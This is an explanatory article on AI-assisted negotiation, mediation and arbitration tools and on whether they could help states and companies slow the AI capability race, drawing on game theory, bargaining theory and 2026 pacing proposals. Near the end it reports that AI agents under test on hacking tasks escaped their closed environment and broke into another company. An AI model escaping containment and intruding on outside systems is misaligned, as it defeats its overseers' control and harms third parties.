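# AI-assisted negotiation tools and the AI capability race between states and companies

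## Why rivals race, and what negotiation tools could change

AI-assisted negotiation tools are AI systems that help people, companies or governments find, agree on, interpret or monitor a deal. In AI governance, they matter mainly because of one possible deal, an agreement to slow the race to build more capable AI. Many of those involved in the race think it is dangerous, but each state or company is reluctant to slow down while the others carry on. Some researchers hope that AI could help the rivals reach such an agreement and keep to it. Others, and sometimes the same people, worry that the tools could speed up the race or give one side an advantage. The tools' effect depends largely on why rivals race.

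In a capability race, states or companies develop more capable AI faster than they would if their rivals held back. As of October 2026, the main states racing are the United States and China, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the US and Alibaba in China. The goal people usually name is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed people at nearly all of it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps et al., 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that competitive pressure already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences could grow as the systems become more capable.

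Negotiation tools could do five jobs in such a contest:

- They can search for deals, that is, for combinations of terms that every party prefers to no deal.
- They can represent a party. An AI delegate negotiates for one side.
- They can mediate. An AI mediator serves all the parties, hears each in private and proposes terms.
- They can settle disputes about what a deal requires in a case its drafters did not foresee.
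- They can monitor compliance. An AI auditor, for instance, inspects one party's confidential data and reports only agreed conclusions to the other.

How much any of this is worth depends on what stands in the way of a deal. Two small games separate the main possibilities.

### Two games that look alike from outside

In both games, two parties each choose once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists the payoff to the party choosing the row, then the payoff to its rival. Higher payoffs are better.

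The first game is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival shows restraint, a party gets 4 by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by showing restraint. Racing is better by 1 in either case, so both parties race and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both showed restraint. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing only its own choice. The 2 is also each party's disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if there is no deal.

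A party that fully believes its rival's promise of restraint still gains by racing, but a penalty for cheating could change that. Suppose the two have agreed not to race, monitoring detects cheating with probability *d*, and the other side then imposes a penalty worth *F*. Racing against a restrained rival is now worth 4 − *dF* on average, so restraint is at least as good once *dF* reaches 1. Monitoring must therefore catch cheating at least half the time if the penalty is 2, or a quarter of the time if it is 4.

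The second game is the trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that each party now ranks mutual restraint first and racing alone second. That gives the game two equilibria, one where both restrain and one where both race. Let *p* be a party's estimate of the probability that its rival restrains. Restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore worth at least as much as racing when *p* is 1/2 or more. Even without a penalty for racing, each side has reason to hold back if it has decent grounds to expect the other to do so.

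An observer who sees two parties racing cannot tell which game they are in, since mutual racing is an equilibrium of both. Penalties can also turn the first game, the prisoner's dilemma, into the second. They work only if one side has kept the deal and can punish the other; if both cheat, both still get 2. With an expected penalty of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma above, restraint pays once *p*, the probability that the rival keeps the deal, reaches 1/2. With an expected penalty of exactly 1, a party would have to be certain that its rival will keep the deal. A deal that starts from the prisoner's dilemma therefore needs both enforcement and some trust.

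### Which game is the AI race?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to ASI is a trust dilemma. They borrow the assumptions of people who want a crash American programme to build ASI, to show that these assumptions count against it. One assumption is that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which has to include the ability to undermine nuclear deterrence. The other is that states act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what ASI would mean.

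If both assumptions hold, a race looks very dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, gambling that the war would stay limited. The project could also lose control of the ASI. A decisive advantage requires a very sudden jump in capability, because a gradual one would give other states time to catch up or intervene, but a sudden jump leaves little time to work out how to control the system. Finally, whoever controlled the ASI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman think that a successful American project would probably end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

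Their own payoffs are more lopsided than those above. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and its restrained rival gets 0. These last two numbers follow the reading that fits their text. The order in their table would swap them, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. With the payoffs used here, restraint is the better choice if a state thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also show restraint. This is why they say that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

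Katzke and Futerman concede that a rational state can still race. In their example, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its ASI, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds off. If it considers Chinese dominance and loss of control equally disastrous, it builds ASI. The case for restraint then depends on lowering that 20%. They are optimistic that this can be done, because an ASI project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and would be distinguishable from most civilian AI work. They add that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, would make this harder.

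The argument is explicitly conditional. A government would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone only if it took the dangers seriously. A government that expected to keep control of its ASI and escape attack would rank racing alone first, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma.

The military assumption is also in dispute. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even AGI far beyond human ability would free a state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. A defender can cut its command systems off from outside networks, randomise its plans or smuggle weapons into the attacker's cities, and nobody can rehearse a disarming strike at scale. He concludes that the prospect of a decisive advantage does not justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks. If he is right, there is less reason to race, but also less of the danger that Katzke and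 Futerman hope will encourage restraint. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still cause trouble.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a model in which the payoffs and the odds of arriving first determine which of the two games applies. Two equal countries each develop AGI at a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to arrive gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still arrives first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Any acceleration lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before subtracting *c*. If this gain exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less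 than *c*, the game is a coordination game with the structure of the trust dilemma. For example, if coming first is worth 10 more than coming second and the slower country has a 30% chance of arriving first, the gain is 2. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma unless they think acceleration would lower each country's payoff by more than 2.

Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, in which AGI could arrive by chance in any round. Cooperation is easier to sustain when steady development yields higher payoffs than mutual acceleration before AGI arrives, and when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. It becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer, which is when an agreement would matter most. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a race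 model could also create conditions for cooperation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to identify where one game turns into the other. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause ASI development or race. The model assumes that pausing is perfectly safe and that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. The result depends on three other quantities. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes all). *C* is the cost of uncontrolled ASI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. σ is technological uncertainty, and the higher it is, the less a lead or a sprint determines who develops ASI first.

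For two equally capable states, and with *B* = 0.15/σ, their formulas reduce to two thresholds. Pausing is the best reply to a pause when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*)) / 0.3 − 1,

and it is the best reply to racing when

*C* ≥ 0.85*W*(e^(*B*) − 1) / 0.3 − 1.

Below the first threshold the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between the two they are in a trust dilemma. Above the second each pauses whatever the other does, and no agreement is necessary. The values that the paper plots give these thresholds for equal states:

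| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty σ | *C* at which pausing answers a pause | *C* at which pausing answers racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. The state will still pause if its rival does, as long as it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Anyone who believes the talk of extinction would put *C* well above 1.6.

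When states are unequal, the leader can prefer to pause while the laggard prefers to race because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this case Subversion. Reassuring the laggard would achieve little here, since it isn't racing out of fear of the leader.

The model makes the strong assumptions that the states choose once, that the race ends when one of them builds ASI, and that both share a single known value of *C*. In practice, the important factor is how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be. As evidence of this, Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and the founding of government safety institutes. These show concern, but they are weak evidence of how much of a lead a government would give up because of it, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently appears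 limited. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025.

None of these models establishes which game the United States and China are playing. In all of them, the answer depends on how large each government believes the shared danger is compared with the gain from getting there first, and the two governments may judge this differently.

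### Why rational rivals fail to strike a deal

Three decades before he wrote about AGI, Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly and some settlement should leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each would win a war with probability one half, and fighting would cost each of them 10. War is then worth 40 to each state, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40. To explain why rational states go to war, we have to identify what keeps them from finding such a split or sticking to it. The same is true of a race that both sides would rather call off.

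Fearon finds two convincing answers. The first is that one party may have private information about its costs, aims or capabilities, and an incentive to misrepresent it. His example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan would have gained by correcting the Russian estimate, but it could not, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

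The second answer is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it and cannot commit to keeping it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other may not survive to retaliate. In the territorial example, suppose that whoever strikes first wins with probability 65%. Striking first is then worth 55 to either side. Both sides still prefer some divisions of the 100 to war, but no division gives both of them 55, so at least one would always gain by attacking first.

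He is less persuaded by a third possibility, that the thing in dispute cannot be divided, because states can usually make side payments, link one issue to another or take turns.

Both of the main explanations apply well to AI. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, published on the forum LessWrong, notes that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not the algorithms running in it, and that capabilities will become harder to judge as companies keep their best models internal for longer. On commitment, the essay considers it more likely than not that a country that built ASI alone would gain a decisive advantage. Other states could then no longer hold that country to the agreements it had signed.

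Fearon's article also says in passing that the stag hunt "would seem easily resolved by communication", at least between a small number of states. This is awkward for anyone who thinks the AI race is a trust dilemma, because they must then explain why the United States and China would not simply talk their way out.

Rivals in a trust dilemma probably race because neither knows the other's payoffs. If a party has the payoffs in the second table but thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival has those in the first, it puts the chance of the rival's restraint at 40% at most, since a rival with the first table's payoffs would race regardless. Restraint requires a chance of at least one half, so the party races, even though its rival may have had the same payoffs and the same doubts. Promises of restraint don't remove these doubts, because a rival with prisoner's dilemma payoffs gets 4 instead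 of 2 if its false promise is believed. Even in a pure trust dilemma, a party that has already decided to race gets 3 instead of 2 if the other side restrains itself, so it too has a motive to promise restraint. Assurance is enough in the trust dilemma only if it rests on something that a party intent on racing could not easily fake.

### Which tool answers which problem

Sorting the five jobs by the obstacle they address gives a rough division of labour:

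| Obstacle to a deal | Tools that bear on it | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No one has found terms that all prefer, or the issue looks indivisible | Search for deals; AI delegates | Authority to make concessions |
| Private information | AI mediators; AI auditors | Trust in the tool, and honest inputs |
| Disagreement over what counts as a breach | Dispute settlement | Willingness to accept a ruling |
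| Commitment problem | Monitoring, including AI auditors | A penalty that the cheat cannot escape |

Tools that search for deals or represent a party probably matter least for the race itself. Rivals already know that the basic deal is mutual restraint, and an AI delegate has the same reasons to bluff as the party it represents. These tools could matter more where the rivals are unequal and the leader wants compensation for stopping.

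Private information is a more promising target. In 1904, Japan could not prove its strength without giving away its plans. An auditor trusted by both sides would ease that difficulty if it could confirm a single fact about a rival's AI programme and keep the rest confidential. However, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* raises the possibility that learning more about a rival's progress makes a country more alarmed.

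Commitment problems are the hardest case, because software can raise the probability of detection *d* but does not by itself provide the penalty *F*. Brundage's chapter in Kreps and colleagues describes penalties governments could use: cutting off access to advanced chips, switching chips off remotely, tariffs, embargoes and, in extreme cases, the threat of force. These work only while the cheat is still vulnerable to them. Once a state has a decisive advantage, *F* falls towards zero and even perfect monitoring no longer deters it. The LessWrong essay discusses possible ways around this, such as AI-based lie detection that would show whether leaders mean to honour a treaty, or an ASI built to refuse to help its own government disempower other nations. Both are speculative, and the second would require rival states to trust how the ASI had been trained.

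The speed of detection thus matters as much as its probability. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) quantifies this for a proposed type of AI chip with a built-in processor that can prove how the chip has been used. It sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Cheating is worse than keeping the agreement if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the first cheater's chance of winning, is less than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe 10% of the time, the agreement holds as long as the first to cheat has less than about a 74% chance of winning. Fast detection keeps that chance close to 50%, because the other side can start racing almost at once.

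The margin is thin, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit drops from 74% to about 56%, and even a modest head start could break the deal. They also treat defeat by a rival state as no better than catastrophe, which makes cheating look riskier than it would to a government that expected to survive defeat.

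## The proposal for AI negotiators and neutral AI mediators

The most direct case for using negotiation tools against the race comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) argues that automated negotiation could help AI companies and nations find "mutually desirable alternatives to racing" and commit to them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think negotiators often miss the best available deal because they have too little time, there are too many parties, or the parties cannot speak openly. An AI system could consider far more possible agreements than a human team, and could use each side's secrets without revealing them. To help the parties commit to an agreement, the paper proposes other tools that would verify treaties and perhaps enforce some of their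 terms.

Much of the argument for the proposal is about timing. Companies will eventually build any tool that sells, so nobody can bring one forward by decades. But if AI is advancing quickly, a few months could decide whether a tool that reduces a risk arrives before the capability that creates the risk. A group can also start work on a useful tool on its own, whereas delaying a dangerous one usually takes agreement. One suggestion is to build benchmarks for negotiation tools, since developers tend to improve whatever they can measure.

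The 2025 paper gives little detail about how an automated negotiation would run. Forethought supplied that detail in its 2026 series *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, particularly in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. The term "defense-favoured" indicates that Forethought wants to accelerate only versions of these tools chosen with the possible harms in mind.

### A negotiation from start to finish

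Suppose two AI companies, a leader and a follower some months behind, are discussing a pause in large training runs, and that competition law lets them do so.

Each company first uses an AI delegate. The delegate reads the company's documents and questions its leaders when their preferences are unclear. From this, it builds a model of which terms the company would accept and how much each one matters to the company. It then studies the negotiation and picks a strategy to get as much as possible for the company.

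The delegates do not bargain only with each other. They also talk in private to an AI mediator, which a trusted third party runs. Say the starting point is a six-month pause with light inspections, and the mediator learns what two changes would be worth to each company:

| Change to the starting point | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months instead of six | −5 | +2 |
| Intrusive inspections instead of light ones | −1 | +4 |

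The longer pause would hurt the leader more than it would help the follower. The stricter inspections would be worth 4 to the follower and set the leader back only 1, so both would benefit if the leader accepted them in return for something worth between 1 and 4. In direct talks, the leader would be foolish to admit how little it would lose, because the follower would then offer only slightly more than 1. The leader might admit this to a mediator that keeps the figure confidential.

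Human mediators often find trades like this, but software can consider many more possible agreements. Twenty clauses with two options each give more than a million combinations, and an AI mediator with a good model of both sides could check them all.

Finally, the mediator proposes a deal, and each delegate takes it back to its company with an analysis of the trade-offs and of how hard it would be to get better terms. If something important comes up earlier and a delegate can't tell what its company would want, it asks the company.

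Forethought concedes that the proposal does not yet work for high stakes, because the necessary security does not exist and nobody knows how to make an AI delegate reliably serve its principal's real interests instead of telling the principal what it wants to hear. It proposes starting where mistakes do little harm, such as negotiating the temperature of an office. Businesses have already gone further. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

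Both gaps matter more in negotiations between AI rivals than in a supply contract. A delegate would need to read some of the company's most valuable secrets, and a leak would give its rival both the research and the lowest offer the company would accept. Faithful representation is also harder for a government, whose ministers may want different things from the same treaty. Diplomats seem to share this caution. Vaswani writes in *AI can analyse crises but cannot negotiate peace* that governments use AI to summarise documents and model negotiating scenarios, but that no serious diplomat would rely on it to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine.

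### Settling disputes about the deal

Suppose the two companies agree to ban training runs above a certain size, and the follower then trains twenty models just under the limit and combines them. The leader calls this a breach, but the follower says the deal allows it. In a trust dilemma, such a misunderstanding could restart the race.

In Forethought's design for automated arbitration, the AI arbitrator reads the contract at the outset, and both sides confirm its interpretation before they go ahead. If a dispute arises, it gathers logs, documents and messages, interviews each party and lets them submit more evidence. It considers the case from the standpoint of legal precedent, common-sense morality and each party, and simulates a debate when reasonable people would disagree. Then it gives a ruling with detailed reasons. Either party can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a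 larger one to bring in human auditors, and can go to court as a last resort.

The parties can also put money in escrow, where a third party holds it and pays it out according to the ruling. Software that detects cheating still has to be backed by a penalty, and escrow collects the money before anyone cheats. But the deposit must be larger than the gain from cheating. Two companies could perhaps post enough money to cover a delay of a few months. No deposit would match the value of a decisive military advantage, and no court has the power to make the United States or China pay.

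Forethought thinks language models can already do basic versions of the proposal's main steps, but doubts their judgement is good enough for high stakes. It says they can't yet weigh conflicting digital evidence about physical events, or be proven neutral to the standard the full design requires. It suggests running AI arbitrators alongside human ones to see how often they agree, with only the humans' decisions taking effect.

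### A deal that looks good to both sides

Forethought wants its mediator to help the parties reach outcomes that are both fair and desired. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a survey of ways AI could harm society as a whole, describes these two aims as sometimes conflicting.

Critch and Russell suggest that AI might reduce the incentives for war by brokering peace treaties. They call this a long shot, but worth exploring because the benefits could be so large. As a first research problem, they propose a video game with two human players, Alice and Bob, and an AI assistant called Medi. Alice can see the goal of the game but has no controller. Bob has the controller but doesn't know the goal. Alice can send Bob a message she writes herself or one that Medi suggests. The team's score is Bob's score in the game minus a penalty for the messages Alice writes herself, so Medi does well if it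 learns to express what Alice wants to say. In the next version, both players have goals and each can affect the other's, and Medi can offer them a contract that takes effect if both accept.

The first game is purely cooperative, so a good Medi would show only that AI can convey one person's aims to another. Fairness and agreement come into conflict when the parties have different beliefs. Both people who take a bet expect to gain, but it can have a positive expected value for only one of them. A mediator can use such a difference in beliefs to close a deal. Suppose two countries each think they have a 70% chance of being ahead in AI two years from now. The mediator proposes that they pause, build a shared stock of 100 units of computing capacity, and in two years give 80 units to whichever is ahead and 20 to the other. Each country expects 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 units, more than the 50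 it would get from an even split. But the two shares always add up to 100, so at least one country's estimate is too high.

A mediator that proposes such deals is exploiting somebody's mistake, but if it refuses to propose them, the parties may walk away. Critch and Russell say that the only way to eliminate this trade-off is to eliminate the difference in beliefs. In a pause agreement, exploiting a mistake is a practical worry as well as a moral one, because once it becomes clear which country was wrong, that country has a reason to leave, which brings back the commitment problem.

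### Evidence from group deliberation

The best evidence that AI can mediate comes from political discussion among members of the public. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind. Much like the mediator in Forethought's sketches, it collects each participant's views privately and then searches for a proposal they can all accept.

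In groups of about five, participants each wrote a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many candidate statements for the group. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, based on what that person had written. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the winning drafts. Participants ranked these drafts and wrote private criticisms of the top one, and the system repeated the process to produce a revised statement.

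In all, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part. The experiment that compared the system with human mediators used 75 groups of six. One member of each group served as mediator and could earn a bonus for statements the others liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the humans' averaged 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the system would outperform a trained diplomat.

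Discussion through the Habermas Machine also brought people closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of the question, rose by about eight percentage points. In the first set of groups, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. There was no such change in 75 other groups whose members only read each other's opinions. The statements did not underweight minority views, which were held by 29% of participants on average and had a weight of about 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Agreement also rose in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, although views on Brexit did not change.

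In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence when the human mediator's statement had won. The convergence may therefore come from private mediation itself, with AI making it faster and cheaper. The system took seconds to write a statement that took a person several minutes.

Later studies have used related methods rather than repeating this experiment. The most relevant is a field trial by Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. Between April and July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used language models and a ranking method that favours statements with support on both sides. They produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with. Reaching this agreement during a war is impressive, but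 the participants already worked for peace and could not make concessions on behalf of a government. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from groups of three that discussed how to allocate money to charity. Average satisfaction was 4.5 whether a group had no AI facilitator or either of two kinds, and people felt about equally well heard in each case.

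The Habermas Machine experiments were very different from bargaining between rivals. Participants had little to gain by misstating an opinion, and endorsing a paragraph about the voting age did not oblige them to do anything. A company that tells a mediator what a pause would cost it may be compensated on that basis, so it has a reason to exaggerate. Tessler and colleagues mention contract negotiations as a possible use, but they make it a condition that participants contribute in good faith. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), notes that a mediator which adds up the strength of people's preferences invites them to exaggerate, which is one reason to count rankings instead. But negotiators have to consider strength of preference when one side is to compensate the other.

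### Why rivals would mislead a perfect mediator

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about bargaining between a buyer and a seller. Each knows what the item is worth to itself but not to the other, and their possible valuations overlap, so neither can be sure in advance that a sale makes sense. Both are free to walk away, and no outsider contributes money. Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that the parties make every deal that would benefit both. This holds for every possible set of rules, including those with an intelligent, incorruptible mediator who hears both sides in secret, so better AI does not remove the limit.

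Suppose the leader in the AI race could sell the follower a pause. The leader would lose *c* by pausing, and the follower values the pause at *v* and would offer something in return, perhaps money or market access. The two numbers are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A pause is worthwhile whenever *v* is greater than *c*.

If the mediator simply asks both sides for their numbers, approves the deal if *v* exceeds *c*, and sets the price halfway between the two, each side has a reason to lie. Suppose the leader's true cost is 0.4 and it expects the follower to be honest. If the leader is honest too, its average gain is 0.09. If it claims a cost of 0.6, it loses the deals in which *v* is between 0.4 and 0.6 but gets a higher price in all the others, and its average gain rises to 0.12. The follower has the same reason to understate what the pause is worth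 to it.

When both shade their numbers in the best way they can, given what the other is doing, the simplest equilibrium has the leader claiming 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the follower claiming 2*v*/3 + 1/12. With a true cost of 0.4 and a true value of 0.6, the leader asks for about 0.52 and the follower offers about 0.48. They fail to agree, although a pause would have left them better off by 0.2 between them. In general, the deal goes through only if

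*v* − *c* ≥ 1/4.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, in this example, no unsubsidised procedure does better on average. To see what is lost, let *d* be the gain from a deal, *v* − *c*. Positive values of *d* have density 1 − *d*. If every worthwhile deal went through, the average gain would be

∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6,

and if only those with *d* of at least 1/4 go through, it is 9/64. The second number is 27/32 of the first, or about 84%.

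With the mediator, only 9/16 of worthwhile deals succeed, or about 56%. The loss in value is modest only because the deals that fail are those with the least to offer the two parties. If the race also endangers everyone else, some of the failed pauses could have been very valuable to people outside the negotiation.

Those people could in principle pay to solve the problem. A sponsor could make honesty each side's best strategy by paying the leader *v* for each pause and charging the follower only *c*, so that neither side's own claim affects its price. Every worthwhile deal would then go through, and each would cost the sponsor *v* − *c*. This averages 1/6, as much as the two parties' entire gain from dealing.

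The theorem matters less when both sides already know that a deal makes sense. If everyone knew that the leader's cost was below 1 and the follower's value above 1, they could set the price at 1 and nobody would need to reveal anything. If both governments came to believe that racing was more dangerous to them than pausing, no payment would be necessary. Private information about costs is the biggest obstacle to a deal when the parties disagree about how bad the race is, as they seem to now.

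### Ways around the theorem

Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes do best by misleading the mediator. It hopes for designs in which parties rarely gain from this, gain little, or gain only in circumstances that are hard to recognise.

The parties can get closer to that by bargaining over many issues at once. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that linking a large number of similar, independent decisions can remove almost all of the loss. Their method limits what each party can claim. Suppose the leader rates how burdensome each of 100 clauses would be from 0 to 1, and its true ratings are expected to be spread evenly. The mediator lets it put only ten clauses in the top tenth of the range, ten in the next tenth, and so on. The leader can't claim that every clause is very burdensome, so it may as well say truthfully which ones burden it most.

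AI systems would be well suited to negotiations with hundreds of clauses, but the clauses of a pause agreement are not independent. A company that is confident of winning the race will find nearly every restriction harmful to its interests, and a quota would force it to understate the harm of some of them. The decision whether to pause at all also outweighs the rest, and splitting it into a hundred clauses doesn't create a hundred separate decisions.

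Repeated dealing is another possibility. A party that needs the same mediator next year has a reputation to lose if its claims turn out to be false, and the mediator can keep a record. This should help with frequent, small agreements, such as exchanging the results of safety tests. It would help less with a pause near the end of a race, when one side may expect no future dealings. Similarly, in Abraham and colleagues' model, cooperation gets harder to sustain as AGI seems closer.

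The reply most relevant to AI, from the online discussion of the sketches, is that the theorem assumes perfectly rational parties. Real negotiators might settle for honesty if they can't work out the details that the best lie depends on. This is plausible for people, but it fits poorly with the rest of the proposal, which gives each party a delegate whose job includes modelling the negotiation and getting the most out of it. A good delegate would be better than its principal at finding the profitable lie. The reply is therefore strongest for a mediator that deals directly with people, and it weakens as delegates improve.

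### Harms, and the case for going ahead

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, writing for Forethought, warn that coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power. They are especially wary of tools for making binding commitments. A party that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat, so rivals might race to be the first to extort the others. Humanity might also lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them.

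The 2026 sketches add that AI companies could collude against the rest of society, criminals could organise more easily, and a small group could plot a coup. People might also behave more selfishly if automated systems replaced the social ties that now sustain cooperation. Some parties will get better tools or get them sooner, and because long automated negotiations could use a lot of computing power, the benefits may go first to the wealthy. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt the tools later than businesses.

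The paper argues for building these tools despite the risks because the benefits could be very large, and because better coordination may be close to necessary for getting through the development of AGI safely. It also argues that somebody will build them in any case, so people who start early can influence which versions appear, how seriously developers take the risks and how widely the tools spread. It describes some applications as safe enough to pursue with confidence, but leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the harms overall.

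The last of these reasons applies only weakly to the tools that a race agreement would need. Forethought's examples of applications with low potential for misuse are open facilitation of group discussions and widely available software for analysing an organisation's rules. It says that confidential tools are most open to abuse, yet rivals with secrets to protect would insist on confidentiality. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether two AI companies using a private mediator were agreeing on a pause or dividing up a market. The argument that the tools are coming anyway is stronger, but it supports working on safeguards and fair access more than it supports speeding up the mediators themselves.

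One reader who commented on the sketches pointed out that if all the tools run on the same class of models, they will share the same weaknesses, even if nobody has bad intentions. If a model handled a certain type of conflict badly, or slightly favoured one kind of position, so would every negotiation system built on it. Suppose the two delegates and the mediator each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous loophole. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it in one negotiation in a thousand, but if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three could miss it as often as one time in ten.

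In a similar discussion about misaligned or manipulated models, one participant suggested running older and cheaper models in parallel and having people investigate whenever the answers differ. That should catch some faults, though not those that older and newer models share because they were trained in similar ways. Using models from different developers would make the checks more independent, but the leading developers are also the competitors. The Chinese government would have good reason to distrust a mediator built on an American company's model, and OpenAI would have reason to distrust one built on Anthropic's.

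## Companies that agree to slow down: the 2026 proposals and a model of them

In 2026, people inside the leading AI companies began to argue in public for slowing down together. They called this pacing, which means keeping capability development slow enough for safety work to keep up. The subject became more urgent in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare.

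### From the employees' letter to Congress

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reason, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, was that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow the whole frontier. OpenAI endorsed the effort, though it placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". A company risks little by supporting such a statement, so its support is weak evidence of how much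 progress it would give up.

In a 4 September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to go further and pace development together without waiting for the federal government.

Eight days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* sets out its three steps:

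1. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits. A model that reached a certain level of hacking ability, for example, might have to pass set safety tests before its developer went further. The companies could also limit computing power, types of training run or the use of AI to improve AI.
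3. Governments, including undemocratic ones, agree on limits and inspect one another's compliance.

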